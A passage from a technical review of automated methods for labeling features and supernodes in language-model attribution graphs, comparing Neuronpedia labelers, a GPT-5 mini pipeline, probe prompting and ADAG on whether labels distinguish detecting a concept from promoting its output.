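The "cities" label came from the logits. The older labeler had found no single theme in the excerpts, but the ten most promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists are all cities, from Nairobi down to Atlanta. The label is a clear improvement, though all the evidence for it concerns what the feature promotes, and "cities" alone sounds like a label for a feature that detects cities. "Say a city" would be safer, because someone who saw "cities" on a node in a graph for the Dallas prompt would probably assume that the node detects "Dallas".

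The new method labeled feature 14110 "say 8" because "8" came after the trigger in every sampled text. Lin reports that with the old method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet could only describe the feature as responding to citation numbers. Lin adds that the promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8. Neuronpedia's list of those tokens confirms this. It consists of code identifiers and misread letters from scans of old books, with no form of 8 in the top ten.

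So the language model put "say" in the label based on a correlation in text, and not in the label based on promotion. This follows the prompt, which, as Lin describes it, calls for "say" when the pattern is in the following tokens and only a name when the pattern is in the logits.

Feature 14110 might still promote 8. The card shows only the ten most promoted tokens, and a feature can favor 8 over the other digits without 8 reaching the top ten. (The token "3" is among the ten it lowers most, which is weak evidence for this.) The feature could also promote 8 indirectly, through features in the five remaining layers. But nobody measured either effect before writing the label. The feature is active on 4.6% of tokens, presumably far more than the share that come before an 8, so its strongest excerpts may not represent most of its activity. This evidence supports a label no stronger than "before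 8 in citations, output unclear". Looking up the feature's logit effect on "8" would be a quick way to learn more.

The logits of feature 13971 give stronger support for a "say" label. Its most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include the digit 1 in three scripts and the word "Eleventh", and it lowers the logits of "2", "3" and the French word for eight. In a graph, though, the labels on this node and the "say number 8" node look equally well supported, and a reader can see the difference only by opening their cards.

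The fourth label, "say one", is more accurate. The tokens that Neuronpedia lists for feature 15676 include the Vietnamese and Dutch words for "each other", as well as "another" and "one", so the feature seems to promote expressions like "one another". Because the label includes only the first word, a reader could easily take it for the number on an arithmetic prompt.

Lin says the language model may miss subtle patterns that run over longer passages because it often works from lists of isolated tokens, though he had not yet found a case where this mattered. A second weakness is the short label format, which can express "X" or "say X" but has no obvious way to express "on X, says Y". If a feature detects one concept and promotes saying another, its label will omit one of them.

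Giving a labeler more lists doesn't guarantee that it will find a pattern. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a later labeler, uses the same kinds of evidence with fewer instructions and is meant for more capable language models. One of its stored labels, for a layer 5 feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B, is a long passage of the labeler's reasoning that never reaches an answer. The triggers include "Lookout", "locked" and "time", and the promoted tokens are fragments in several scripts. The best pattern the labeler finds is a specific word plus whatever is expected next, which would fit almost any feature. A jumbled logit list is also unsurprising in a layer this early.

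### The pipeline of Patel, Zhang and Hu

Patel and colleagues automate more of the work. Their pipeline uses GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to label every feature in a pruned graph and then group the labels into supernodes. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents if it has about 585.

GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating excerpts, the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt behind the graph. Its instructions make the excerpts the primary evidence. It may use the prompt only to resolve ambiguities, which guards against labeling a feature "Texas" just because the question is about Dallas. The promoted tokens count only when they form a clear, consistent pattern, and then they can outweigh a broader label from the excerpts. The model answers with a label of up to five words and a short elaboration, which,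 unlike the Neuronpedia format, leaves room to mention both what the feature detects and what it promotes.

To choose between "X" and "say X", the labeler mainly considers what kind of word the feature fires on:

- If the triggers are content words, such as "Texas" or "capital", the label is the concept itself.
- If the triggers are structural words that set up what follows, such as prepositions, articles or punctuation, the label is "say" plus whatever follows.
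- If one specific thing consistently comes right after the trigger, that also supports "say X".
- If the evidence is unclear, the labeler should leave "say" out, because "say X" is the stronger claim.

The reasoning is plausible, since a late feature that fires on "the" before the names of capitals is unlikely to be detecting the word "the". The rule would also have helped with the Llama neuron that fires on "is" in phrases about state capitals. Another labeler described that neuron only by what triggers it.

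But a trigger's part of speech doesn't measure output, so the rule can fail in both directions. A feature that tracks lists of cities might fire on the commas between them, and the rule would label it "say a city" even if it didn't promote city names. Conversely, the trigger rule alone would have labeled the "say governor" feature in the Dallas graph "state names", and the feature's consistent list of promoted tokens seems to have prevented that. Under the instructions, the labeler should ignore promoted tokens that look like noise and rely on the text. For Neuronpedia's feature 14110, which has bracketed numbers, constant 8s and a meaningless logit list, this would quite possibly produce "say 8" again.

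### Grouping the labels

In the second stage, GPT-5 mini sees the descriptions from the first stage, the original prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens. It no longer sees the excerpts or logit lists. The grouping has three phases:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposes named groups and sorts these features into them. It can leave a feature ungrouped.
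2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50. Here it should create new groups only rarely.
3. It cleans up the result by merging equivalent groups, renaming unclear ones, moving misplaced features and dropping groups that have no connection to the prompt.

In all three phases, Patel and colleagues forbid merging a group that promotes a concept with a group that represents it. They call this a hard constraint and tell the model that a single misplaced feature justifies splitting the group or moving the feature. A group's name may contain "say" only if its members' descriptions already do, and renaming may not turn one kind of group into the other.

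This keeps reading a name separate from producing it in the finished graph, as the "Aunt Sally" example requires. It also means that the grouping model can't correct a wrong label from the first stage. If the labeler wrote "Texas" for a feature that mainly promotes "Texas", the grouping model has no logit list that would reveal the mistake, and it isn't allowed to add the missing word.

The pipeline also deliberately discards many correct "say X" labels. It treats groups such as "say 'of'" or "say 'is'" as grammar and leaves their members ungrouped. It would do the same with a feature like one that Neuronpedia labels "say 'the'". This removes clutter on most factual prompts, but it is poorly suited to some of the team's evaluation graphs. Four of the fifteen evaluation prompts test grammar, including "The keys on the cabinet", which continues with "are". In a graph for that prompt, "say 'are'"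 would be the supernode next to the answer. The general rules make an exception for prompts about grammar, but the first-phase instructions forbid grammatical groups under any circumstances.

### How the groups scored

The fifteen graphs come from the circuit-tracer library, and people had already grouped their features by hand. Patel and colleagues compared those groups with their own on two tests, using GPT-5 mini as the main judge. In the feature detection test, the judge reads a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one that belongs to the group. In the text detection test, it reads ten excerpts and has to pick the five that activate features in the group.

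| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 81.9% | 81.7% | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – | – |

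People and the pipeline score about the same on text detection, at 72.0% and 70.9% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The pipeline does much better on feature detection, but part of that gap probably comes from how the test works. The nine wrong options are features from the same graph that the annotator left ungrouped. People grouped about 34 features per graph and ignored hundreds, many of which may have fit their groups. The full pipeline considered every feature, so the ones it left ungrouped are mostly irrelevant and easy to rule out. Consistent with this, the scores stay between 80.8% and 83.1% as the pipeline goes from the top 50 features to the top 200, then rise to 93.4% when it sorts all of them. The top-50 row is the fairer comparison with people because the groups are of similar size, and the pipeline still leads there by 14 points.

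Even that lead may partly reflect the scoring method. The pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group are similar. A person might group two features because both have edges to the same later node, even if their excerpts are about different things, and would lose points.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the labels that people wrote. For every group, whoever made it, the team had a language model describe the members and then summarize those descriptions. The judge saw only the summary, so the test did not cover a human annotator's choice between "basketball" and "say basketball".

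### Why the scores can't catch a missing "say"

Suppose the labeler calls a feature "Texas" when its role is to promote the word "Texas". In the text detection test, the judge sees excerpts full of Texas place names next to excerpts from features about other things, and it will match the Texas excerpts to the label whether or not the label describes the feature's role correctly. In the feature detection test, the wrong options concern other subjects, so the judge never has to choose between "Texas" and "say Texas". A group that broke the ban by mixing the two kinds of feature would probably do well too.

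Patel and colleagues also tested individual descriptions. In one test, the judge sees a feature's excerpts and promoted tokens and has to pick its description out of ten. It succeeds 79.9% of the time. The promoted tokens give the judge some evidence about the feature's output, but the other nine descriptions belong to other features, so a description that covers only what activates the feature, or only what it promotes, can still be the best match.

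Some scores do depend on a feature's effect on the output. Boggust and colleagues use one that compares a feature's description with the text a model writes when the feature is turned up and when it is switched off. A description that wrongly calls the feature a detector may fail this test.

### Recovering Texas 97 times out of 100

Patel and colleagues then tested the pipeline on a task with a known intermediate step. They wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about other countries, and checked whether the pipeline produced a group for the unnamed state or country. It did for 97 prompts. For two others, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline hadn't grouped them, and for the last, the pruned graph had no such features.

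This is a strong result for finding the concept, but the count doesn't distinguish groups that detect a concept from groups that promote saying it. The team looked for the expected word, or its stem, in the group names and corrected obvious mismatches by hand. In their example, the answer "Islam" matches a group called "say Islam". By the same rule, a "say Texas" group counts as having found Texas. On the Dallas prompt, that would be a different finding from a group that detects Texas, because a "say Texas" group would promote a wrong answer.

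An intervention in the same paper partly makes up for this. When the team switched off the recovered groups, the probability of the correct capital fell, and when they doubled the groups' activity, it rose. This held both on prompts the model initially got right and on ones it got wrong. Groups that mainly promoted the name of the state should have had the opposite effect, so most of the recovered groups probably do act as intermediate steps. The labels alone could not have supported that conclusion.

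The team also ran the pipeline on the same prompts with the model's raw MLP neurons as nodes. The pipeline placed only 21.6% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features, and Patel and colleagues suspect that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Neurons are also harder to label because their activation can be negative, which reverses their effect, so a neuron that promotes a word on one text can suppress it on another. The team wrote two descriptions for each neuron and used the one that matched its sign on the prompt.

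### Using the labels to search for interesting graphs

Labels written by a language model let researchers annotate more graphs than a person would have time to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia text and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was, based mainly on the names of its groups. They reviewed the ten most promising by hand and found two worth presenting, one of them about rivers.

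The other graph is for the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". It has groups for several award categories, such as animation and documentaries, and the team suggests that the model promotes several continuations in parallel. That interpretation holds only if the groups promote saying the categories. If they only respond to a sentence about film awards, the graph contains related concepts but no competing answers. A judge that reads little besides group names depends entirely on the labeler to distinguish these cases correctly, and it looks specifically for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

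### The limits that the authors report, and the arithmetic test

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline is simple. They tested one model, one set of transcoders and one annotating model, on fifteen reference graphs and a fairly easy factual task. They don't give the grouping model a feature's layer, the token it fired on, or the graph's edges. ADAG and another recent method, probe prompting, instead use how nodes behave on chosen prompts. The edges are the most serious omission for the present question, because features with Texas on both sides can't be labeled reliably without them.

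Their arithmetic experiment shows that scores can stay high even when the labels miss a lot. They annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% were named for something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% were of the "say a number" kind. Only 12 groups, about 1%, were named for a step in the calculation. The graph for 60+90 had groups for the digits of years and for plus signs that mean "at least", but none for carrying or for the rough size of the sum.

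But on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores may measure whether a group is coherent rather than whether it reveals anything about the computation. The failure isn't surprising if Gemma-2-2B has features like Claude's _6 + _9 features, because five stored excerpts from ordinary text would rarely show what such a feature detects.

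## Labels derived from what a node does on chosen prompts

Stored excerpts show a feature on the text that activated it most strongly. For the addition features, those excerpts hid what a labeler most needed to know. The alternative is to choose prompts that suit the question and measure the node on them. Probe prompting runs each feature on a few sentences related to the original prompt and labels it by where it fires. ADAG uses a set of similar questions and measures which prompt tokens activate each node and which candidate answers the node raises or lowers.

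### How probe prompting sorts features

Giuseppe Birardi released the first version of probe prompting in November 2025. The LessWrong post about it, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, expresses medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on one small model. The evidence then consisted of graph statistics and stability across prompts, and interventions were only planned. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), the newest version, adds 44,596 interventions in four subject areas.

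The method starts from a graph of Gemma-2-2B, built with a cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. It keeps the most influential features, which together account for 95% of the total influence. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the prompt and its answer, and writes four or five probe prompts about them. The probes keep the original's sentence structure where possible and vary the content. For the Dallas prompt, they include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". These sentences already contain their answers, so the method records where a feature fires in finished text and does not record which word the model would choose.

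Next, the method divides tokens into functional ones, such as "is", "the" and "of", and semantic ones, which carry content. The functional tokens come from a fixed list of 87 English words. Each feature then gets a signature, a short set of numbers that summarize its activity across the probes:

- Peak consistency is the fraction of probes on which the feature peaks on its most common peak token.
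- Distinct peaks is the number of different tokens on which it peaks.
- Functional confidence reflects how often the peak falls on a functional token. Semantic confidence is one minus the share of probes where it does.
- The functional gap is 100 × (strongest activation on a functional token − strongest on a semantic token) / strongest activation overall.
- Sparsity is the median, over the probes, of (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation.

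The rules below turn the signature into a role. They apply in order, and the first match wins.

| Order | Role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic (dictionary) | Peak consistency at least 0.80 and at most one distinct peak |
| 2 | Say-X | Functional gap at least 50, functional confidence at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | Sparsity below 0.45 |
| 4 | Semantic (concept) | Layer 3 or earlier, or semantic confidence at least 0.50, or functional gap below 50 |
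| 5 | Review | Everything else, which the method discards |

A functional gap of 50 means the feature's strongest response to a content word is at most half its strongest response to a function word. Sparsity below 0.45 means its average activation is more than 55% of its peak, so it is active across most of the sentence. Birardi and Paulo place Say-X features in the later half of the network, but layer 7 is just past the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

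The order of the rules and their cutoffs have some odd consequences. A feature that peaks on "is" in every probe meets the first condition as printed, so it is labeled a detector of "is" before the Say-X rule can apply. A layer 5 feature that fires on varied function words just before an answer will usually end up in Review and be dropped from the graph, regardless of what it promotes. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs. They list sensitivity to the thresholds as unmeasured, although an appendix reports that moving any of four main cutoffs by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features.

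The last labeling step is to name the feature. A semantic feature takes the name of the content word on which it fires most strongly, such as "Texas". A relationship feature gets a name like "(containing) related". A Say-X feature takes the name of the nearest content word within seven tokens. The method searches forward from words such as "is" and "the", backward from "of" and the possessive "'s", and in both directions from conjunctions and punctuation. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

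### Where a Say-X feature fires and what it promotes

The Say-X rule uses only the position of the feature's peaks and its layer, and the name comes from nearby words in the probes. The method doesn't use the feature's logit effect or its outgoing edges, even though a label like "Say (Austin)" sounds like a claim about output. The label therefore means only that a feature outside the earliest layers fires on function words near "Austin".

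An example from Birardi and Paulo shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. On the Dallas prompt, feature 74108 in layer 20 fires weakly on "is", which by itself suggests that it detects that word. On the probes it fires on "is", "as" and "the", and by far most strongly on a "the" right before "capital city". The method labels it "Say (capital)", which is better than "is". However, the feature also fires fairly strongly on the "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin", where the next word is a capital's name, so it may promote the word "capital", the names of capitals, or both. The obvious way to check would be to look at its logit list.

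Chosen prompts improve on stored excerpts here because the labeler can vary what comes before and after the trigger. Four or five prompts may be enough to show that a feature fires on "is" whatever the sentence is about. But the next word is still only correlated with the feature's activity, as it was in the excerpts behind Neuronpedia's "say number 8".

Birardi and Paulo's comparison of the Dallas graph with a graph for Oakland, California, suggests that this often matters. The two graphs share 148 features. The method puts 119 of them in the same supernode in both graphs and the other 29 in different ones. Fifteen of those 29 are in "Say (Austin)" in the first graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second.

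A feature's logit list doesn't change between prompts, so any of these fifteen features that specifically raised "Austin" would also raise it on the Oakland prompt, where that answer is wrong. More likely, they promote capitals in general or indicate that a place name comes next, and the city in the label comes from the probes. "Say a capital" would be a safer label, if the logit lists support even that. Detection labels can also change between prompts, and four of the shared features go from "Texas" to "California".

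Birardi and Paulo consider such changes appropriate because they want labels to describe a feature's role on the prompt rather than in general. That aim is reasonable, but a reader will probably take "Say (Austin)" to mean that the feature helps the model choose Austin over Sacramento. A feature that raises the scores of all capitals helps the model say "Austin" after the Dallas prompt without helping it make that choice. To check whether a feature favors Austin, the labeler would have to compare the node's effects on the Austin and Sacramento logits.

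Among the features that two state graphs share, 76.6% keep their supernode, 16.2% change in this way, and 7.3% move to an unrelated supernode. For prompts about books, 39.7% move to an unrelated supernode, which Birardi and Paulo attribute partly to trouble matching literary names. The word list also caused problems on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", where the Say-X rule either never applied or searched in the wrong direction until the researchers added French function words.

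### How the probe-prompting groups perform

On the Dallas prompt, the method groups 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, including "Texas", "Austin", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". About 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through these features, compared with 30% in a hand-annotated graph. A lower share would be expected in the hand-annotated graph because it groups only 21 features. The percentage also doesn't depend on what the supernodes are named.

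The interventions are a better test. Birardi and Paulo take a pair of prompts with different answers, such as one about Indiana and one about Minnesota. They reverse the features labeled for Indiana, amplify those labeled for Minnesota, and check whether the model's answer changes from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. They do the same with random features, matched for number and layer, and with the most influential features in the graph.

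| Question about | Pairs | Labeled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages show how often the new answer appeared. The gaps are large in the first three rows, but the labeled features had more chances to succeed. Each prompt has three fields, such as city, state and capital, and the labeled column gives the best result over all seven combinations of these fields. The intervention strength was also tuned where the default failed. The random column gives the best result over three random sets, also with tuning. For the most influential features, only one set was tried per pair. With all three fields at the default strength, the labeled features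 succeeded on 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4% of pairs.

Being able to choose a combination of features can matter a lot. In a separate comparison, Birardi and Paulo used Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The 200 most influential features, used as a single set, redirected the answer to Austin from 2% of those states. In an earlier run, where the researchers could select subsets of these features, the figure was 82%. The subsets relied on the pipeline's labels, so this doesn't count against the labels, but it means the table measures the effects of the grouping and the extra attempts together.

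One control separates the two fairly well. The researchers shuffled the labels on the hand-annotated Dallas features and again tried all seven combinations. The answer changed to Austin for none of the 49 states, compared with 38 with the correct labels. The pipeline's own groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states, but they amplified about 97 features at a time, while the hand-made groups needed four.

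The evidence for paintings is weak. On the 56 pairs that allow a direct comparison with the most influential features, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an abstract on the ICML conference site, Birardi and Paulo claim that the supernodes steer the model as predicted in all four subjects, and they report 45,596 interventions. The longer paper claims only that the supernodes beat the baselines, which fits its results better.

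These experiments show that many features labeled for Minnesota are related to Minnesota. Success also varied by field. Averaged over the four subjects, swapping only the features for the entity in the prompt succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the unstated intermediate step and 24.7% for the answer. But the swaps select features by field, and the capital field seems to include both "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". The results would probably look the same if the method had confused features that detect Austin with features that promote saying it.

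### ADAG's attribution profiles

*ADAG* measures a node's output as well as its input. Its nodes are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method would also work with transcoder features. For each prompt, a neuron gets an attribution profile made up of two lists of numbers. The first is its input attribution, with one number per prompt token:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

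Here xᵢ is the token's embedding and a is the neuron's activation. The derivative ∂a/∂xᵢ describes how the activation changes as the embedding changes, so the product estimates how much of the activation comes from that token. The second list is the neuron's output contribution, with one number per candidate next token:

output contribution to token j = a × ∂zⱼ/∂a

where zⱼ is the logit of candidate j at the answer position. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and each additional unit of activation would raise the "Austin" logit by 0.3 and lower the "Texas" logit by 0.1. Its contributions are then 0.6 to "Austin" and −0.2 to "Texas". (These numbers are invented.)

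The derivatives come from a version of the model with its attention patterns and other nonlinear parts frozen, so they still leave out effects that work by changing attention.

Unlike the logit list on a Neuronpedia card, the output contribution includes indirect effects through later neurons and later token positions. It also covers only the model's top candidates on the prompt (five by default) instead of the whole vocabulary, so a neuron that mainly promotes a token outside that set will appear to do very little.

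Including indirect effects is useful, but it makes it harder to tell neurons that detect a concept from neurons that promote saying it. An early neuron that detects "Texas" may promote "Austin" by activating later neurons, while a late neuron may promote it directly. Both contribute positively to "Austin", but only the late neuron should be labeled "say Austin". Their input attributions may help to tell them apart, since the late neuron probably depends on the word "capital" as well as on "Dallas", but the labeler still needs the edges between the two neurons to be clear about which is which.

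### The charge of locality bias

*ADAG* criticizes excerpts and logit lists for what it calls locality bias. It argues that labeling with either one relies on the assumption that a feature can be described by what it represents at the token where it fires, when the feature may depend on much earlier tokens and affect much later ones.

To test the input side, the team picked 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found each neuron's 20 strongest activations in 1,000 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, and calculated how much of the input attribution fell on the nearest preceding tokens. The previous eight tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the attribution went to tokens further back.

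On the output side, they measured how much every neuron contributed to the logit of the correct next token in 100 documents. In layer 0, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier token position more than half the time, but this was less common in later layers.

The second result supports the earlier warnings about logit lists for nodes in early layers or at positions before the answer.

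The first result is only a limited problem for excerpts, because an excerpt usually shows much more than eight tokens, so a reader can see the earlier words that matter. The shading doesn't show which of those words the feature depended on, but input attribution does. A labeler that sees only trigger tokens is in a worse position because it doesn't see the earlier words at all. Neither experiment measured whether people or language models write worse labels as a result. The percentages also leave out the marker at the beginning of the text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers. The team suspects that the marker's large share is a side effect of how attention works.

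### Grouping nodes that agree on both sides

To group neurons, *ADAG* compares their profiles. For each prompt on which two neurons both appear in the graph, it calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions, A, and of their output contributions, C. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. Negative values become zero, and the harmonic mean then combines the two:

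similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

The method averages this over the prompts. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two values. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have very different effects, with A = 0.9 and C = 0.1, their similarity is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, C becomes zero and so does the similarity. Two neurons therefore need to be similar in both what they respond to and what effects they have to be grouped together.

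Neurons that respond to the same words often have opposite effects. If "Dallas" activates two neurons, and one promotes "Texas" while the other suppresses it, a group containing both would have no accurate output label. The team counted how often such pairs occurred in groups built from state-capital questions. A pair counted as opposing only if the two neurons' contributions had opposite signs on every entry.

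| Method | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups | Variation in group size, 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG, harmonic mean | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 |
| ADAG, ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| ADAG, ordinary mean, rescaled | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.47 |
| k-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 |
| Ward clustering | 14.6% | 12.4% | 3.28 |
| Simple spectral clustering | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 |

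The last three are standard algorithms that treat a neuron's whole profile as one long list. They tend to produce one huge group and many small ones, as the last column shows, and a huge group is likely to contain neurons with opposing effects.

The harmonic mean accounts for only part of the improvement. With an ordinary mean, the rest of the method still reduces opposing pairs to between 0.2% and 1.5%. Without a normalization step that keeps the groups balanced, the harmonic mean gives 11.7% opposing pairs at 64 groups, no better than k-means. The groups are also not very distinct. On a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, the harmonic version scores 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups by hand.

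Prompts chosen for the task help most clearly with arithmetic. Patel and colleagues derived group names from stored excerpts, and for arithmetic those names almost never referred to a step in the calculation. *ADAG* ran Llama on all 10,000 two-digit additions and produced 256 groups. Its graph for 18 + 24 has groups such as "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and units are different. The labels are also still incomplete, since the "sums near 42" group is also active for sums near 140.

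### Separate descriptions of input and output

*ADAG* then produces two descriptions of each group. A version of Llama trained for this purpose writes the input description from the prompts, with the most important tokens marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the output description from the prompts and their candidate answers. Each answer has a score from −10 to 10 for how much the group raises or lowers it.

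A second language model tries to predict the actual numbers from the description. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, so 1 is perfect. Input and output are scored separately, so a description that covers only what activates a group can't get credit for describing the group's output. The tests that Patel and colleagues used had no such check.

The team compared the model's descriptions with a person's for eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand from the Dallas graph.

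| Group | Input, human | Input, model | Output, human | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

*ADAG* compares the model with one expert annotator, who saw the same examples and wrote new descriptions. From this comparison, it concludes that the model is about as good as people at describing inputs and "vastly better" at describing outputs. The scores therefore don't measure how good published group names such as "say Austin" are, or how well a tracer would do with full cards and edges.

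The comparison also favors the model. It wrote 20 descriptions for each group, and the team kept the one that scored highest on the same kind of score the table reports. The paper mentions no selection for the annotator. This probably matters, because in a separate test, going from 5 to 20 attempts substantially improved the model's input scores. On the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may predict better from its own phrasing. The model's lead on outputs may well be real, since it matched or beat the annotator on all eight groups, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

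The individual rows are more informative for labeling. Both the input and the output of "Texas" were easy to describe. For "state", the annotator described the input almost perfectly and the output poorly, so knowing what activates a group doesn't guarantee knowing what it does. The inputs of the three "say" groups were harder to describe. The annotator averaged 0.69 on them and 0.83 on the other five groups, and the model averaged 0.57 and 0.90. That makes sense if the triggers of the "say" groups have less in common. More surprisingly, nobody described the output of "say Austin" well. Perhaps its neurons also affect answers to questions about other states, which the name doesn't mention.

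A description can score high and still be hard to read. The input description for the group that includes Dallas lists "hard drinks" and "visited" next to the city's name, and another begins with "mustacheardownloader".

In the final step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both descriptions and writes a label of one to three words for the graph. The labels still show suppression, because the instructions require labels such as "not[southern capitals]" for groups that lower the scores of certain answers, but they often don't show whether a group detects a concept or promotes saying it. In the example given to the model, a group responds mainly to "Dallas" and promotes "Texas" and cities in Texas. The example gives "Texas" as the correct label, although the rule for two-part labels would produce "on Dallas, says Texas". The instructions also forbid the word "promotion" as too vague.

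Group 7 from the state-capital questions shows this drawback. Its input description is "the word 'capital'", and its output description is that it promotes the first word or syllable of a capital's name. Combining the two would make a good label, such as "on 'capital', says the start of a capital's name". The published tables instead call it "capital initials" in one place and "capital city initiation" in another.

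## How labeled nodes are joined into an account of a circuit

Once the nodes have labels, an analyst reduces the graph to a diagram of a few boxes joined by arrows and reads it as a description of what the model did. For the Dallas prompt, the diagram is read as showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. Each box is a labeled supernode, and each arrow is a set of edges. An analyst who draws an arrow is making a claim about both boxes it connects.

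An edge connects the source's decoder to the target's encoder, so an edge from A to B means that what A writes is part of the reason B fires. The edge doesn't show why A fired or what B does next. The label on a node in the middle of a chain must describe both what makes the node fire, to explain the incoming edge, and what it writes, to explain the outgoing edge.

### The Dallas graph, link by link

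The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues summarize its graph as two steps, Dallas → Texas and Texas + capital → Austin. The table breaks these steps into single links and lists what must be true on each side for the link to make sense.

| Link | What the source has to write | What has to make the target fire |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | That the place is in Texas | Information about Texas, without the word |
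| "capital" → "say a capital" | That the text concerns a capital | A point where a capital's name should come next |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | Texas, in a form later features can use | Texas, when the text asks for a capital |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | Support for the names of capitals | A capital's name being due, when the state is Texas |
| "say Austin" → "Austin" logit | The output direction for "Austin" | Nothing further, since a logit only adds up its inputs |

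The link from "capital" to "say a capital" depends on what the "capital" features write and on what makes the "say a capital" features fire, but the labels describe neither. "Capital" describes what makes the source features fire, and "say a capital" describes what the target features promote. The labels omit the same information wherever a detection feature feeds a "say X" feature, which is often where an account of a circuit moves from the question to the answer.

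A large positive edge weight shows that the source's unlabeled output matches the target's unlabeled input, but it doesn't show what they have in common. To find that out, the analyst has to go back to the cards and read both.

The scores of the human annotator in *ADAG*, who described Llama's version of the circuit, give a rough idea of how well people understand these sides. On the two sides that the link from "capital" to "say a capital" depends on, the scores were 0.792 and 0.853. On those for "say a capital" to "say Austin", they were 0.518 and 0.665. (The output scores measure effects on candidate answers rather than on the next group, so they are only a stand-in for what the link needs.)

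The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" depends on what information the "Dallas" feature passes on, which its excerpts can't show. A feature that fires on the city's name might convey that the text is about a city, an airport or a football team. Its edge to "Texas" is the evidence that it conveys the state. The prompt never mentions Texas by name, so a "Texas" feature that is active on it must respond to more than the word, even if the word appears in all of its strongest excerpts.

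The plus sign in "Texas + capital → Austin" suggests that "say Austin" needs both inputs, but the edges alone can't establish that. Suppose "Texas" and "say a capital" each contribute 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If the feature's threshold is 3, it fires only when both contribute, but if the threshold is 1, either one is enough. The graph has the same two edges in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking up the threshold or running the model with one of the sources switched off.

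The last link is the easiest to check, because the logit list on the card is direct evidence for it.

Some paths skip a step. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists here with "shortcut" reasoning, in which the model gets from the prompt to "Austin" without the intermediate state. A diagram with both kinds of arrow doesn't show how much each contributes. The pruning method from Ameisen and colleagues offers a way to estimate this, because it defines the strength of a path as the product of its rescaled edges. Suppose "Texas" gets 0.6 of its input from "Dallas", "say Austin" gets 0.4 from "Texas" and 0.1 straight from "Dallas", and the "Austin" logit gets 0.5 from "say Austin". Then:

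path through Texas = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12

shortcut = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

With these invented numbers, the path through Texas carries about 70% of the two paths' total. But the measure uses absolute values, so a path that lowers the score of "Austin" counts as much as one that raises it.

### What the two-step claim requires of the labels

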